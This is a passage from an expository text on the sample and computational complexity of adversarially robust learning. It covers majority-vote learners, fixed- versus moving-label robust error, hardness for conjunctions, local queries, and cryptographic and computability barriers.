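The test is to remove one example, form the vote from the remaining m − 1, and check whether the adversary can fool the vote on the removed example. Let q be the number of examples on which the adversary can do this. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q is at most 60d for any m and any choice of examples.

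1. For each of the q failures, fix one alteration that fools the vote, and call it the witness. Among the subsets without the removed example, at least half yield a classifier that is wrong on the witness. These subsets are half of all 2^m, so at least a quarter of all subsets yield a classifier that is wrong on this witness.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. For the average to be this high, at least one subset in 16 must yield a classifier that is wrong on q/5 witnesses or more.
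3. On q fixed points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns of mistakes once q is at least d. Some single pattern with q/5 or more mistakes must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
4. If a subset contains an example, its classifier is right on that example's witness. So every subset that yields this pattern must leave out all the examples whose witnesses the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of them, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets leave them all out.
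5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially.

The perturbation map matters only in step 4, and the number of alterations available to the adversary makes no difference there, because the witnesses, once fixed, are q ordinary points to which the usual limit on patterns applies. An adversary facing a single RERM classifier can inspect it and then search for its flaws, but fooling the vote requires one alteration that works against at least half of the classifiers at once. In the class with isolated flaws, this happens only if RERM returns the same classifier for at least half of the subsets.

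To bound the robust error using this test, suppose d = 10 and we draw 60,001 random examples. We pick one at random as the test input and train on the other 60,000. At most 600 of the 60,001 possible picks lead to a mistake, so the expected robust error is at most 1%. Solving the inequality in step 5 numerically for d = 10 gives at most 348 mistakes, which lowers the bound to 0.58%.

This guarantee holds on average over training sets. To get one that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form one vote from the first quarter of the data, another from the same data plus one more example, and so on up to nearly the full set. The final classifier is a majority vote over these votes.

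The proof also helps explain when a proper learner is good enough. In some classes, any majority vote of members can be replaced by a single member that agrees with the majority wherever the vote is lopsided enough. The projection number k measures how lopsided the vote must be. It is the smallest integer, at least 2, such that for every collection of members, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the votes go against it.

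For thresholds, k = 2, because the majority vote of several cuts is the median cut. For intervals, k = 3, if the empty interval counts as an interval. With k = 2, a single interval would have to match every majority vote, but a majority of intervals can give label 1 on two separate stretches. With k = 3, it only has to match votes of more than two thirds. If more than two thirds of the intervals contain a point on the left, and more than two thirds contain a point on the right, then more than one third contain both points and everything between them. No point between them can therefore get label 0 from more than two thirds of the intervals.

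Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner needs at most on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples for robust learning. For the combined class of Montasser and colleagues, k is infinite because a vote of many different members has no flaws, even though each member has some.

### The cost in training runs

No computer can run RERM on all 2^60,000 subsets, but both 2026 papers show that a random selection of order d* subsets, plus logarithmic terms, is enough. These runs can all happen in parallel, unlike the boosting rounds of the 2019 learner, which also needed on the order of m^d RERM calls. With d = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, m^d is about 6 × 10^47.

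Still, d* can be exponential in d, and Montasser proved that a learner that can access the class only by calling RERM needs at least d* calls in the worst case. For every d and every number of examples, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that, for any such learner making fewer than d* calls, at least one class in the family and one distribution lead to a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some member of that class has zero robust error. For d = 10, 2,046 calls are too few, even with a trillion examples.

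In Montasser's construction, for every set of at most 2^d − 1 classifiers in the class, some input is mislabeled by exactly those classifiers. Each example has a random group of classifiers, which includes nearly the whole class but never the one perfect classifier. The adversary can replace the example with any input that only members of its group mislabel, so nearly every other classifier fails on nearly every example. But the class is so large that, however much data there is, many bad classifiers happen to make no mistakes on the training set, even under attack, and RERM may return any of them.

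With d = 1, each input has at most one dissenter and d* is 3. Suppose the learner has made two calls and received the classifiers f and g. Then there are two inputs, u and v, that look like this:

| Input | Correct label | Label from f | Label from g | Label from every other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (dissenter: f) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v (dissenter: g) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs u and v need opposite labels, but f gives both the same label, and so does g, so no combination of f and g can distinguish them. The construction also shuffles the inputs so that their positions reveal almost nothing about their labels. The learner can only guess, and is wrong about half the time. With a third member different from f and g, the majority vote is always right, because at most one of the three is wrong on any input. For general d, a majority vote of 2^(d+1) − 1 different members is always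 right for the same reason, while a vote with one fewer member can tie.

Ordinary learning doesn't need this extra data. A single run of empirical risk minimization, which picks the member of the hypothesis class with the fewest mistakes on the training set, needs close to the minimum number of examples. Montasser cites recent work showing that a majority vote of three runs reaches the optimal rate.

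The lower bound depends on the learner's limited access to the class, though. A learner that could inspect the class could give each input the label that most members give it, which is always correct in this construction, and would need no training data. But adversarial training is normally used with the limited access, as a procedure that takes in data and returns one network. For linear classifiers, where d* equals d, the number of calls is not a great obstacle, and for feed-forward networks of simple threshold units, d* is at most polynomial in d.

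Running RERM even once may be the harder problem. Both theorems assume that RERM finds a member with the fewest robust errors, which can be intractable, and adversarial training only approximates it. Montasser points out that in the realizable setting an efficient RERM would give an efficient robust learner. So if d* is moderate and no efficient robust learner exists, RERM cannot be run efficiently either. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would generalize better than a single one in practice.

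### How this fits with the Gaussian task

The 2026 theorems do not contradict the gap on the Gaussian task. They compare the hardest distribution for standard error with the hardest one for robust error, whereas the Gaussian result compares the two kinds of error on a single, very easy task. For linear classifiers with d coordinates, whose VC dimension is also d if the boundary has to pass through the origin, the numbers of examples at a fixed target error are:

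| | Low standard error | Low robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian task, fixed reach of the adversary | 1 | order √d, up to a log factor |
| Hardest distribution | order d | order d |

In the worked example with 10^8 coordinates, 41 examples were enough for low robust error. On the hardest distribution, reaching 1% error requires on the order of 10^10 examples, whether the target is standard or robust error. So robustness can multiply the data needed on an easy task many times and still leave it far below the worst case. The older 2019 bound for linear classifiers was of order d², which would have allowed robustness to multiply even the worst-case number by d.

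The bound for finite lists gives a similar result. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the hard part of the Gaussian task amounts to choosing among about 2^d distributions, so RERM over the corresponding list of classifiers needs on the order of d examples. The averaging learner needs fewer because it uses the distribution's Gaussian shape.

Robust learning can need less data than ordinary learning for a particular class and perturbation map. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which the class contains all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Ordinary learning is impossible here because the class has infinite VC dimension. But only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust against this adversary, and if one such classifier is perfect, a single example is enough to identify it.

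In the worst case, an imitator must be able to imitate any demonstrator in a class, on any distribution of inputs. If its training examples are independent random draws from that distribution, it needs at most a constant factor more of them to be robust than to be accurate.

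## When the correct answer changes with the altered input

The 2026 theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri show that robustness raises the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor, but they assume that an altered input keeps the label of the original. That assumption is reasonable for photographs but often wrong for a program that imitates an assistant. If someone changes the message "delete the old files" to "don't delete the old files", a competent assistant acts differently, and the program should too. When the correct answer can change, the constant-factor guarantee fails, and a learner may be unable to choose between just two candidates.

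### Two definitions of robust error

Let c be the target function, which gives the correct label of every input, including altered ones. Robust error can then mean either of two things, of which the first is the definition used so far:

fixed-label error of h = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

moving-label error of h = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

The fixed-label version is called "constant-in-the-ball" or "corrupted-input" risk, and the moving-label version is called "exact-in-the-ball" or "error-region" risk. The two risks are equal if no allowed alteration changes the correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, expect this for images and voice recordings, where small enough changes rarely affect what a person sees or hears. In other tasks, either risk can be larger.

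For example, suppose the data consist of 000 and 111, equally often, the correct label is always the first bit, and the adversary may flip one bit. We can compare the target itself, which outputs the first bit, with a classifier that outputs the majority of the three bits.

| Classifier | Standard error | Fixed-label error | Moving-label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit (the target) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
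| Majority of the three bits | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the adversary changes 000 to 100, the correct label changes from 0 to 1. The target outputs 1 on the altered input and the majority outputs 0, so the target is wrong if predictions are scored against the original label, and the majority is wrong if they are scored against the new one. The majority is the sensible classifier if the bits are readings from three sensors that measure the same thing and the adversary has tampered with one, but not if the first bit is a switch and the other two are irrelevant.

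With fixed labels, then, even the target function can have errors. A parity function, for example, outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the function's fixed-label error is 100% on any distribution. The moving-label error of any target, by contrast, is always zero.

Fixed labels can also reward the wrong behaviour on images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed pictures slightly, but enough that human labellers judged them to belong to a different class. Models proven robust to changes of that size kept giving the old answer. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models more prone to this failure.

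The main advantage of fixed labels is that a learner can measure its error using only the original input's label, which is in the data. The moving-label error depends on labels that nobody has collected. For this reason, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines both errors but analyzes only the fixed-label one. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) also uses fixed labels, in a game where the learner sees only the altered input before it predicts. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, noted that researchers had studied moving labels much less.

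Some definitions of robustness are compromises. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts an alteration as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier to be constant around an input only within the distance over which the best possible predictor is also constant.

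### Why an imitator needs moving labels

For an imitator, the target is the demonstrator's policy and the inputs are contexts, such as the conversation so far. If an adversary edits the context, the correct action is whatever the demonstrator would do in the edited context. With fixed labels, the imitator would have to do what the demonstrator would have done in the original context, which the imitator never sees. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would fail this test whenever an edit changes what the demonstrator would do. The compromises don't help much either, because they don't restrict what the imitator does after those edits.

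Fixed labels are appropriate, however, when, for example, a program imitates a human driver and the adversary tampers with the camera feed but not with the road. The driver would have seen the real road, so the correct action is the one for the original scene.

An imitator with low moving-label error also closely follows what the demonstrator would do on the altered input, including the demonstrator's mistakes. If a forged message would deceive the demonstrator, a faithful imitator acts as if deceived too, so low error does not guarantee safety.

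### One flipped bit can make learning impossible

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that trivial classes are the only classes of functions on n bits that a learner can learn with low moving-label error from polynomially many examples, whatever the distribution. This holds even if the adversary may flip only one bit. A trivial class contains either one function or two functions that differ on every input, so the learner needs at most one example to identify the correct function.

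In the simplest case, the target is either "the first bit" or "the second bit", and the two bits are always equal in the data. Both targets agree on every example, so no amount of data shows which is correct. When the adversary flips the first bit, the targets disagree, so any answer the learner's classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Its moving-label errors against the two targets therefore add up to at least 100%, and at least one of these errors is 50% or more, even though its standard error can be zero.

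The same argument works for any non-trivial class. Such a class contains two functions that agree on some input and differ on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, the functions must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. So they agree on some input z but differ on a neighbour one bit flip away. If the data are concentrated on z, the learner cannot tell the functions apart, but the adversary can reach the neighbour. In the full proof, every input has some probability, but a sample of polynomial size will probably miss the inputs that distinguish the two functions.

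As on the Gaussian task, the lack of data affects an ideal mixture as much as it affects an efficient imitator. A Bayes mixture over the two single-bit targets would keep them at equal weights forever, so it would predict 1 with probability one half on the altered input.

With fixed labels, the same task is trivial. Both targets have an error of 100%, so any classifier does at least as well as the better of the two. If one of two candidates has zero fixed-label error, RERM needs 369 examples to reach an error of 1% with 95% confidence, according to the formula for finite lists. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that the formula also holds for moving labels, provided the learner can find a classifier with no moving-label errors on the training set. But the training set does not contain the labels needed to check this.

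### How many flips a conjunction can withstand

Data concentrated on a single input are unusual, so Gourdeau and colleagues also considered the uniform distribution, in which every bit is a fair coin toss. They studied a very simple class, the monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in some chosen set are 1, and 0 otherwise. On the order of n examples are enough for low standard error. The learner starts with all n bits in the set and removes each bit that is 0 in an example with label 1.

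When the correct label can change with the altered input, this class becomes unlearnable from polynomially many examples once the number of bits the adversary may flip grows faster than log n. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits, the adversary may flip 10, and the target is one of two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies each conjunction with probability about one in a million. With 100,000 examples, there is an 83% chance that both conjunctions label every example 0, in which case the learner cannot tell which is the target.

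The adversary, though, can often make one conjunction true without affecting the other. Typically, about half of a conjunction's 20 bits are already 1, and if at least 10 are, the adversary can set the rest to 1. The adversary can do this for at least one of the two conjunctions on 83% of inputs. If all the training labels were 0, any classifier therefore has a moving-label error of at least 41%, averaged over the two possible targets, whereas always answering 0 has a standard error of only one in a million.

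The table gives the number of examples at which the learner still has a 50% chance of seeing only the label 0, for conjunctions whose length is twice the number of flips.

| Bits the adversary may flip | Bits in each conjunction | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 355 |
| 10 | 20 | about 360,000 |
| 20 | 40 | about 4 × 10^11 |
| 32 | 64 | about 6 × 10^18 |

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that a learner facing r flips needs at least 2^(κr) examples, for any κ below 2 and large enough n. With κ close to 2, each additional flip multiplies this bound by nearly four. If r is a·log₂ n, the bound is nearly n^(2a), which is polynomial as long as a stays fixed. If r grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

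Below that threshold, the ordinary learner for conjunctions is robust if it has enough data. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this for up to order log n flips and all distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. If the target is short, the label 1 comes up often enough for the learner to identify the target exactly, which leaves no moving-label error. If the target is long, a typical input has too many zeros among the relevant bits for the adversary to make the target true. The learner's classifier never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0, so both stay at 0.

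With 1,000 fair bits, 10 flips and a 1% error, a "long" target has 35 bits or more. About 340 billion examples are enough to identify any shorter target with 95% confidence, so "learnable" can still mean an impractical amount of data. The lower bound is a few hundred thousand examples, far below this upper bound.

The 2022 work on decision lists extended the positive result to lists of if-then rules that each test at most a fixed number of bits. It left open the larger question of whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples automatically withstands log n bit flips under the uniform distribution. Every class studied up to then was consistent with the answer being yes.

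### When small errors are within reach of almost every input

A few months before the result on conjunctions, Diochnos and colleagues proved lower bounds that cover many more classes but assume a stronger adversary. For a training set of m examples, a rich enough class contains two functions that differ on a fraction of about 1/(100m) of inputs. The training set probably includes none of those inputs, so it doesn't show which function is the target. For one of the two targets, the learner's classifier is therefore wrong on at least half of those inputs.

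An error on so few inputs would normally be harmless, but in high dimensions almost every input is close to it. Take 1,000 fair bits and any set that contains 1% of all inputs. An adversary who can flip about 37 bits can move half of all inputs into this set, wherever it lies. More generally, if a set has probability 1/m, about 99% of inputs are within a distance of order √(n·ln m) of it. (Distances here are in units that make the typical length of an input about n.) An adversary with reach b can thus use the learner's remaining errors unless the number of examples is at least

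m = 2^(constant · b²/n)

The number of examples needed is superpolynomial for a reach of √n·(log n)², and withstanding every attack whose reach grows more slowly than n takes exponentially many. With 10 flips on 1,000 bits, b²/n is only 0.1 and this bound is vacuous, while the bound for conjunctions is in the hundreds of thousands. Diochnos and colleagues left open how weak an adversary can be and still force a superpolynomial number of examples. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, any number of flips that grows faster than log n turned out to be enough.

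The bound of Diochnos and colleagues also holds for half-spaces, which divide the inputs by a flat boundary, when the inputs are Gaussian. It applies to at least half of those whose boundary passes through the centre.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm for learning half-spaces on Gaussian and similar inputs when labels are fixed. For any fixed accuracy, it runs in polynomial time, and its output is robust except on a share of inputs proportional to the adversary's reach. This doesn't conflict with the lower bound of Diochnos and colleagues, which concerns reaches too long for the algorithm's guarantee to be useful. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, an adversary with a reach of 3 can already push 99.7% of inputs across a boundary through the centre, so no such half-space is robust at that distance with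 fixed labels. The lower bound concerns even longer reaches, where the target still makes no errors if the correct label changes with the input, but the learner cannot find a good enough approximation of it.

The adversary is stronger if it can also delete training examples. It can remove the few on which two possible targets differ, which keeps the learner's error from shrinking as data accumulate. Diochnos and colleagues showed that an adversary with a reach of roughly √n then defeats every learner, with any amount of data, even if it deletes as little as 1/n^10 of the examples. All the remaining examples have correct labels, so an imitator's developers would find no bad demonstrations to remove.

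### Asking about inputs near the training data

A learner that lacks the labels of nearby inputs could ask for them, and this works in the three-bit example. The data cannot distinguish the first bit, the second bit, the third bit and the majority as targets, but the labels of 100, 010 and 001 can. If exactly one of these inputs has label 1, the target is the bit that is 1 in that input. If all three have label 0, the target is the majority.

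Asking for labels is not enough in general. In their work on local queries, Gourdeau and colleagues considered conjunctions that may require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0, again under the uniform distribution. Even with 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) label queries, a learner facing r flips has an expected moving-label error of more than 5% on some target. With 20 relevant bits, there are about a million possible combinations of required values, and each answer of 0 rules out only one. The result holds however far from the training examples the learner may ask. Gourdeau and colleagues left open whether label queries near the data help with monotone conjunctions, where every required value is 1.

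A much more powerful query, the local equivalence query, makes learning possible again. The learner submits its whole classifier and one training example. The reply either confirms that the classifier agrees with the target on every input within a certain radius of the example or gives an input where they differ.

These queries make conjunctions learnable on every distribution. The learner starts with a classifier that imposes all 2n possible conditions, "bit i is 1" and "bit i is 0" for every i, and drops those that an example with label 1 contradicts. The classifier is always at least as strict as the target, so any counterexample is an input that the classifier wrongly rejects. Each counterexample removes at least one condition, so there can be at most 2n of them. For 1,000 bits, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, about 110,000 examples and 112,000 queries are enough, however many bits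 the adversary may flip.

The query radius must equal the adversary's reach, though. Suppose every data point is the all-zeros string, and the target is either "the first r bits are all 1" or "the first r + 1 bits are all 1". Both functions are 0 on every input fewer than r flips from the all-zeros string, so queries with a smaller radius can't distinguish them. An adversary with r flips can reach an input where the functions differ.

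For other classes, the number of queries per example is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is infinite for thresholds on the line, because the adversary can always find another counterexample between the previous ones. It is finite if the adversary has limited precision. For example, it is 8 on an interval of length 1 with a precision of 0.001.

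An imitator that can consult its demonstrator during training is mostly limited to label queries, the weaker kind, such as "What would you do in this situation?" A person can answer that, at least if the situation makes sense. Gourdeau and colleagues mention a 1992 experiment in which an algorithm asked people to label handwritten characters it had generated, and many looked meaningless to them, which is one reason to keep queries close to real data. An equivalence query would be "Is there any situation similar to this one in which I would act differently from you?" To answer it reliably, the demonstrator would have to know how the imitator behaves in all similar situations, and an input of 1,000 bits has more than 10^23 variants within 10 bit flips.

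Developers can approximate equivalence queries by searching for situations in which the imitator seems to go wrong and asking the demonstrator about those. Gourdeau and colleagues regard this as a form of adversarial training. Like other adversarial training, the search may miss disagreements, and the guarantee for conjunctions depends on confirming that none remain. An imitator that can still ask or abstain after deployment has an easier task, since it needs the demonstrator's answer only for the altered context it faces.

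## Tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that when altered inputs keep their original labels, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. But their proofs don't limit the learner's running time. For some tasks, a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier and ordinary learning is trivial, yet no efficient algorithm can learn robustly. Proofs that such tasks exist either cover only certain kinds of algorithms or rely on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

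### An exposed label and a hidden one

The simplest example comes from *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). It uses a pseudorandom function F, which uses a secret key to map any 128-bit string to a single bit, and an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have flipped. The data source produces each input in four steps.

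1. It tosses a coin for the label, 0 or 1.
2. It picks a random string s of 128 bits and computes F(s).
3. It writes down s, followed by F(s) if the label is 0 and by the opposite bit if the label is 1.
4. It encodes this message of 129 bits with the code, and puts the label itself in front.

A standard code with 8,192 bits can protect a message of this size against any 1,000 flips, so we can let the adversary flip up to 1,000 bits of the input. Learning without an adversary is trivial because the first bit is the label. A robust learner can't rely on that bit because the adversary can overwrite it. The rest of the input still determines the label, but recovering it requires computing F.

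| Who classifies | Method | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Read the first bit | 0% | 100% |
| Holder of the key | Decode the message and compare its last bit with F(s) | 0% | 0% |
| Learner with unlimited time | Find a key that fits 9,172 examples, then do the same | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Efficient learner without the key | Any | 0% | about 50% or more |

(The figures for unlimited time hold with 95% confidence.)

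The last row follows from Valiant's observation that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function. Once the adversary has set the first bit to 0, a classifier that is right noticeably more than half the time must be predicting F(s) for new strings s.

More examples don't help, as long as their number is polynomial. Letting the learner choose which inputs to have labeled doesn't help either, because a pseudorandom function must, by definition, look random even to an efficient algorithm that can query it anywhere. The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, since overwriting one bit defeats every efficient learner.

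Without the exposed bit, no efficient algorithm could learn this task, even with no adversary. The exposed bit makes ordinary learning easy but leaves robust learning as hard as before. The code ensures that a robust classifier exists. Without the code, the adversary could flip a bit of s, and even someone with the key could no longer recover the label.

### Statistical queries and a hidden subspace

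Bubeck and colleagues introduced the exposed coordinate in 2018, in a task that hides the label with geometry instead of cryptography. Their hardness proof applies to algorithms in Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, which receive averages instead of individual examples. Such an algorithm submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. For example, a query could estimate how often the label is 1 and the third coordinate is positive.

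About T/τ² real examples are enough to answer T queries to precision τ, so on the order of a million examples are enough for 100 queries at a precision of 0.01. Most known learning algorithms fit the model, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

The hidden part of the task uses pairs of distributions that have the same averages in many respects but do not overlap. A small pair shows how this is possible:

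- A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each.
- B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and the values −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each.

For both A and B, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The average of x⁴ is 1 for A and 3 for B. Yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. With more points chosen in a similar way, the two distributions can match the Gaussian in the first m of these averages, for any m, but the gap between their values shrinks roughly like 1/√m.

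Bubeck and colleagues blur the points slightly and pick k random perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, an input's coordinate comes from A if its label is 0 and from B if its label is 1. The input is Gaussian along all directions perpendicular to these k. Someone who knows the k directions can classify robustly by checking whether most of the k coordinates lie near the values of A or those of B. With the small pair and 100 hidden directions, inputs with different labels are at least 7.3 apart before the blurring, so an adversary who can move each input by at most 3.6 cannot move two of them to the same point.

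A learner that doesn't know the directions has to find them, but both classes look almost exactly Gaussian along most directions. With the small pair, the learner could search the averages of all products of four coordinates, roughly d⁴/24 of them. If A and B match the Gaussian in m averages, the learner has to search products of m + 1 coordinates instead, and m grows with d in the actual construction.

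Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical-query algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries, for some constant c > 0, to reach a robust error of 1%. The bound holds even if the query answers are more precise than any polynomial number of examples could make them. On the order of d examples are enough to identify the right subspace on a finite list, so the obstacle is not a lack of data. Adding a coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other lets a linear classifier solve the ordinary task, but an adversary that can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference between the classes.

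The result had two weaknesses. First, the robust classifier tolerates alterations only up to slightly less than √(log d), while a typical input has length √d. With a million dimensions, the alterations must be smaller than 4, while a typical input has length 1,000. Second, the result covers only statistical-query algorithms. In 2018, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for these algorithms but easy for others involved solving linear equations over finite fields. Nearest-neighbour methods are not statistical-query algorithms either, but Bubeck and colleagues expected them to fail on this task too, because an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions.

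### A generator with a trapdoor

Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, addressed both weaknesses with a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. In their task, one class consists of outputs of such a generator and the other of truly random strings.

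Suppose the seeds have 500 bits and the outputs 1,000. Only 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are outputs, and a random string has less than one chance in ten billion of being within 100 flips of any of them. So a classifier that answers "generated" whenever the input is within 50 flips of some output is almost never wrong, even if an adversary flips any 50 bits. In general, such a classifier can tolerate alterations comparable in size to the inputs.

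Nobody can run this classifier, because it compares the input with 2^500 outputs. With an ordinary generator, no efficient classifier does better than chance, even on unaltered inputs. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier list of four explanations for adversarial vulnerability missed this case, where a robust classifier exists and can even be known, but may take too long to compute.

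The construction makes efficient classification possible by using a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder recognize the outputs. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator uses a number N that is the product of two large primes. It turns the seed into a square modulo N. Then it repeatedly takes the square root modulo N, always choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs whether each number is odd or even.

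With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting value of 4, the sequence is 4, 9, 25, 16 and 4 again. The number 9 is a square root of 4 because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. For large N, nobody knows how to take these roots efficiently without N's two prime factors. Each input from this class begins with its seed, so someone who has the primes can run the generator again and compare the result with the input.

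The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without knowing the prime factors of N. Under this assumption, the outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't know the primes.

Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the classifier that tolerates large alterations is not the one that is efficient. If the adversary has damaged the input, someone who knows the primes has to search for the original among all the strings the adversary could have started from. For an input of 2,000 bits, that means about 1.3 billion candidates after three flips and about 3 × 10^26 after ten. The known efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of flips. According to Degwekar and colleagues, whether a better method than this search exists is an open problem in computational number theory.

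### Using only one-way functions

Error-correcting codes solve this problem, as in the task with the exposed label and the function F. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, since pseudorandom functions can be built from them. In the general theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, a classifier that has the key can tolerate flips in an eighth of the bits, and they sketch a version that tolerates flips in almost half.

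If no efficient algorithm can compute the secret function with any key, then every robust classifier for the task is inefficient. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because almost every function is hard enough. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, and for practically all of them, no program of 10,000 bits or fewer is right on even 60% of the inputs. However, producing the data may then be as hard as computing the function. A one-way function f avoids this problem, because the source can first pick a secret z, then publish f(z) together with one bit of information about z that is hard to work out from f(z).

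Another task has no exposed coordinate. It uses 1,250 secret bits and 10,000 fixed random subsets of them. A codeword records whether each subset contains an odd number of ones. Different secret bits give different codewords. Inputs labeled 0 are codewords, and inputs labeled 1 are codewords with every bit flipped.

On unaltered inputs, the task is a linear algebra problem, because adding two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword. After enough examples, a learner can check whether a new input is a combination of codewords it has seen and can generate new inputs of both classes.

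Random flips make the linear algebra useless. Distinguishing a codeword with random errors from a random string is the problem of learning parity with noise, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A classifier with unlimited time could withstand about 1,000 flips in an input of 10,000 bits. Someone who builds a trapdoor into the code can classify efficiently despite about 10 flips. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no trapdoor makes efficient classification possible at 1,000 flips. Under that assumption, a system can learn to generate perfect examples of each class and still be unable to classify slightly damaged ones.

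### Why such tasks imply cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. One-way functions exist if some task has an efficient robust classifier but a single efficient adversary can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing.

In the proof, this adversary alters random inputs from each class. The robust classifier can still distinguish the two resulting distributions, so they hardly overlap. But no efficient algorithm with access to examples can distinguish them, because such an algorithm would be a successful learner. By a known theorem, any two distributions with both properties give a one-way function if an efficient algorithm can sample from them. If the task has some further natural properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

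Together with the construction from pseudorandom functions, this shows that such tasks exist if and only if one-way functions do. Proving that these tasks exist assuming only P ≠ NP would therefore give a long-sought derivation of one-way functions from P ≠ NP.

Degwekar and colleagues see the converse as grounds for optimism, because they would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification gave rise to public-key cryptography. They suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn one probably exists and researchers have not found it yet.

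As they acknowledge, the converse uses a very demanding definition of hardness, which images do not seem to meet. It requires that the same adversary defeat every learner and that no efficient learner do noticeably better than guessing. Guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, but the network that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 classified 62.5% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A task can be too easy to yield cryptography by this route and still be too hard to learn to a robust error of 1%, so the theorem does not settle whether an efficient algorithm could improve on that network enough to match the robustness of human vision.

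### When no algorithm can learn robustly at all

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, require only that the learner be an algorithm that eventually finishes. They construct a class that such an algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense. Enough data also determines a nearly optimal robust classifier for this class, but no algorithm can find one in the agnostic setting.

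In this construction, every statement of formal logic has three inputs of its own, u, v and w, and every possible proof has one input. The adversary can replace u with any proof input, and w with either v or the input of any proof of the statement. It cannot alter v. Suppose half of the data are u with label 1, a sixth are v with label 1, and a third are w with label 0.

If the statement has no proof, the best choice is to label both v and w as 0, which gives the wrong answer only on v. If the statement has a proof, the adversary can turn both u and w into the same proof input, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. The better choice is then to label everything 1, which gives the wrong answer only on w. The table shows the lowest robust error possible for each choice.

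| Label given to v | Statement has no proof | Statement has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

A learner that always came within 10 percentage points of the best classifier would have to label v according to whether the statement has a proof. Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide this for every statement. A computer can check any particular proof, but it may never be able to confirm that none of the infinitely many possible proofs works.

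A computer can always count a classifier's ordinary mistakes on a sample, but not always its robust mistakes, because a single example may have infinitely many alterations. Robust learning can still be possible. In another example by Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, an algorithm learns robustly even though no algorithm can evaluate robust mistakes for every classifier in the class. The algorithm chooses from a smaller set of classifiers whose robust mistakes are computable and which always includes an optimal one.

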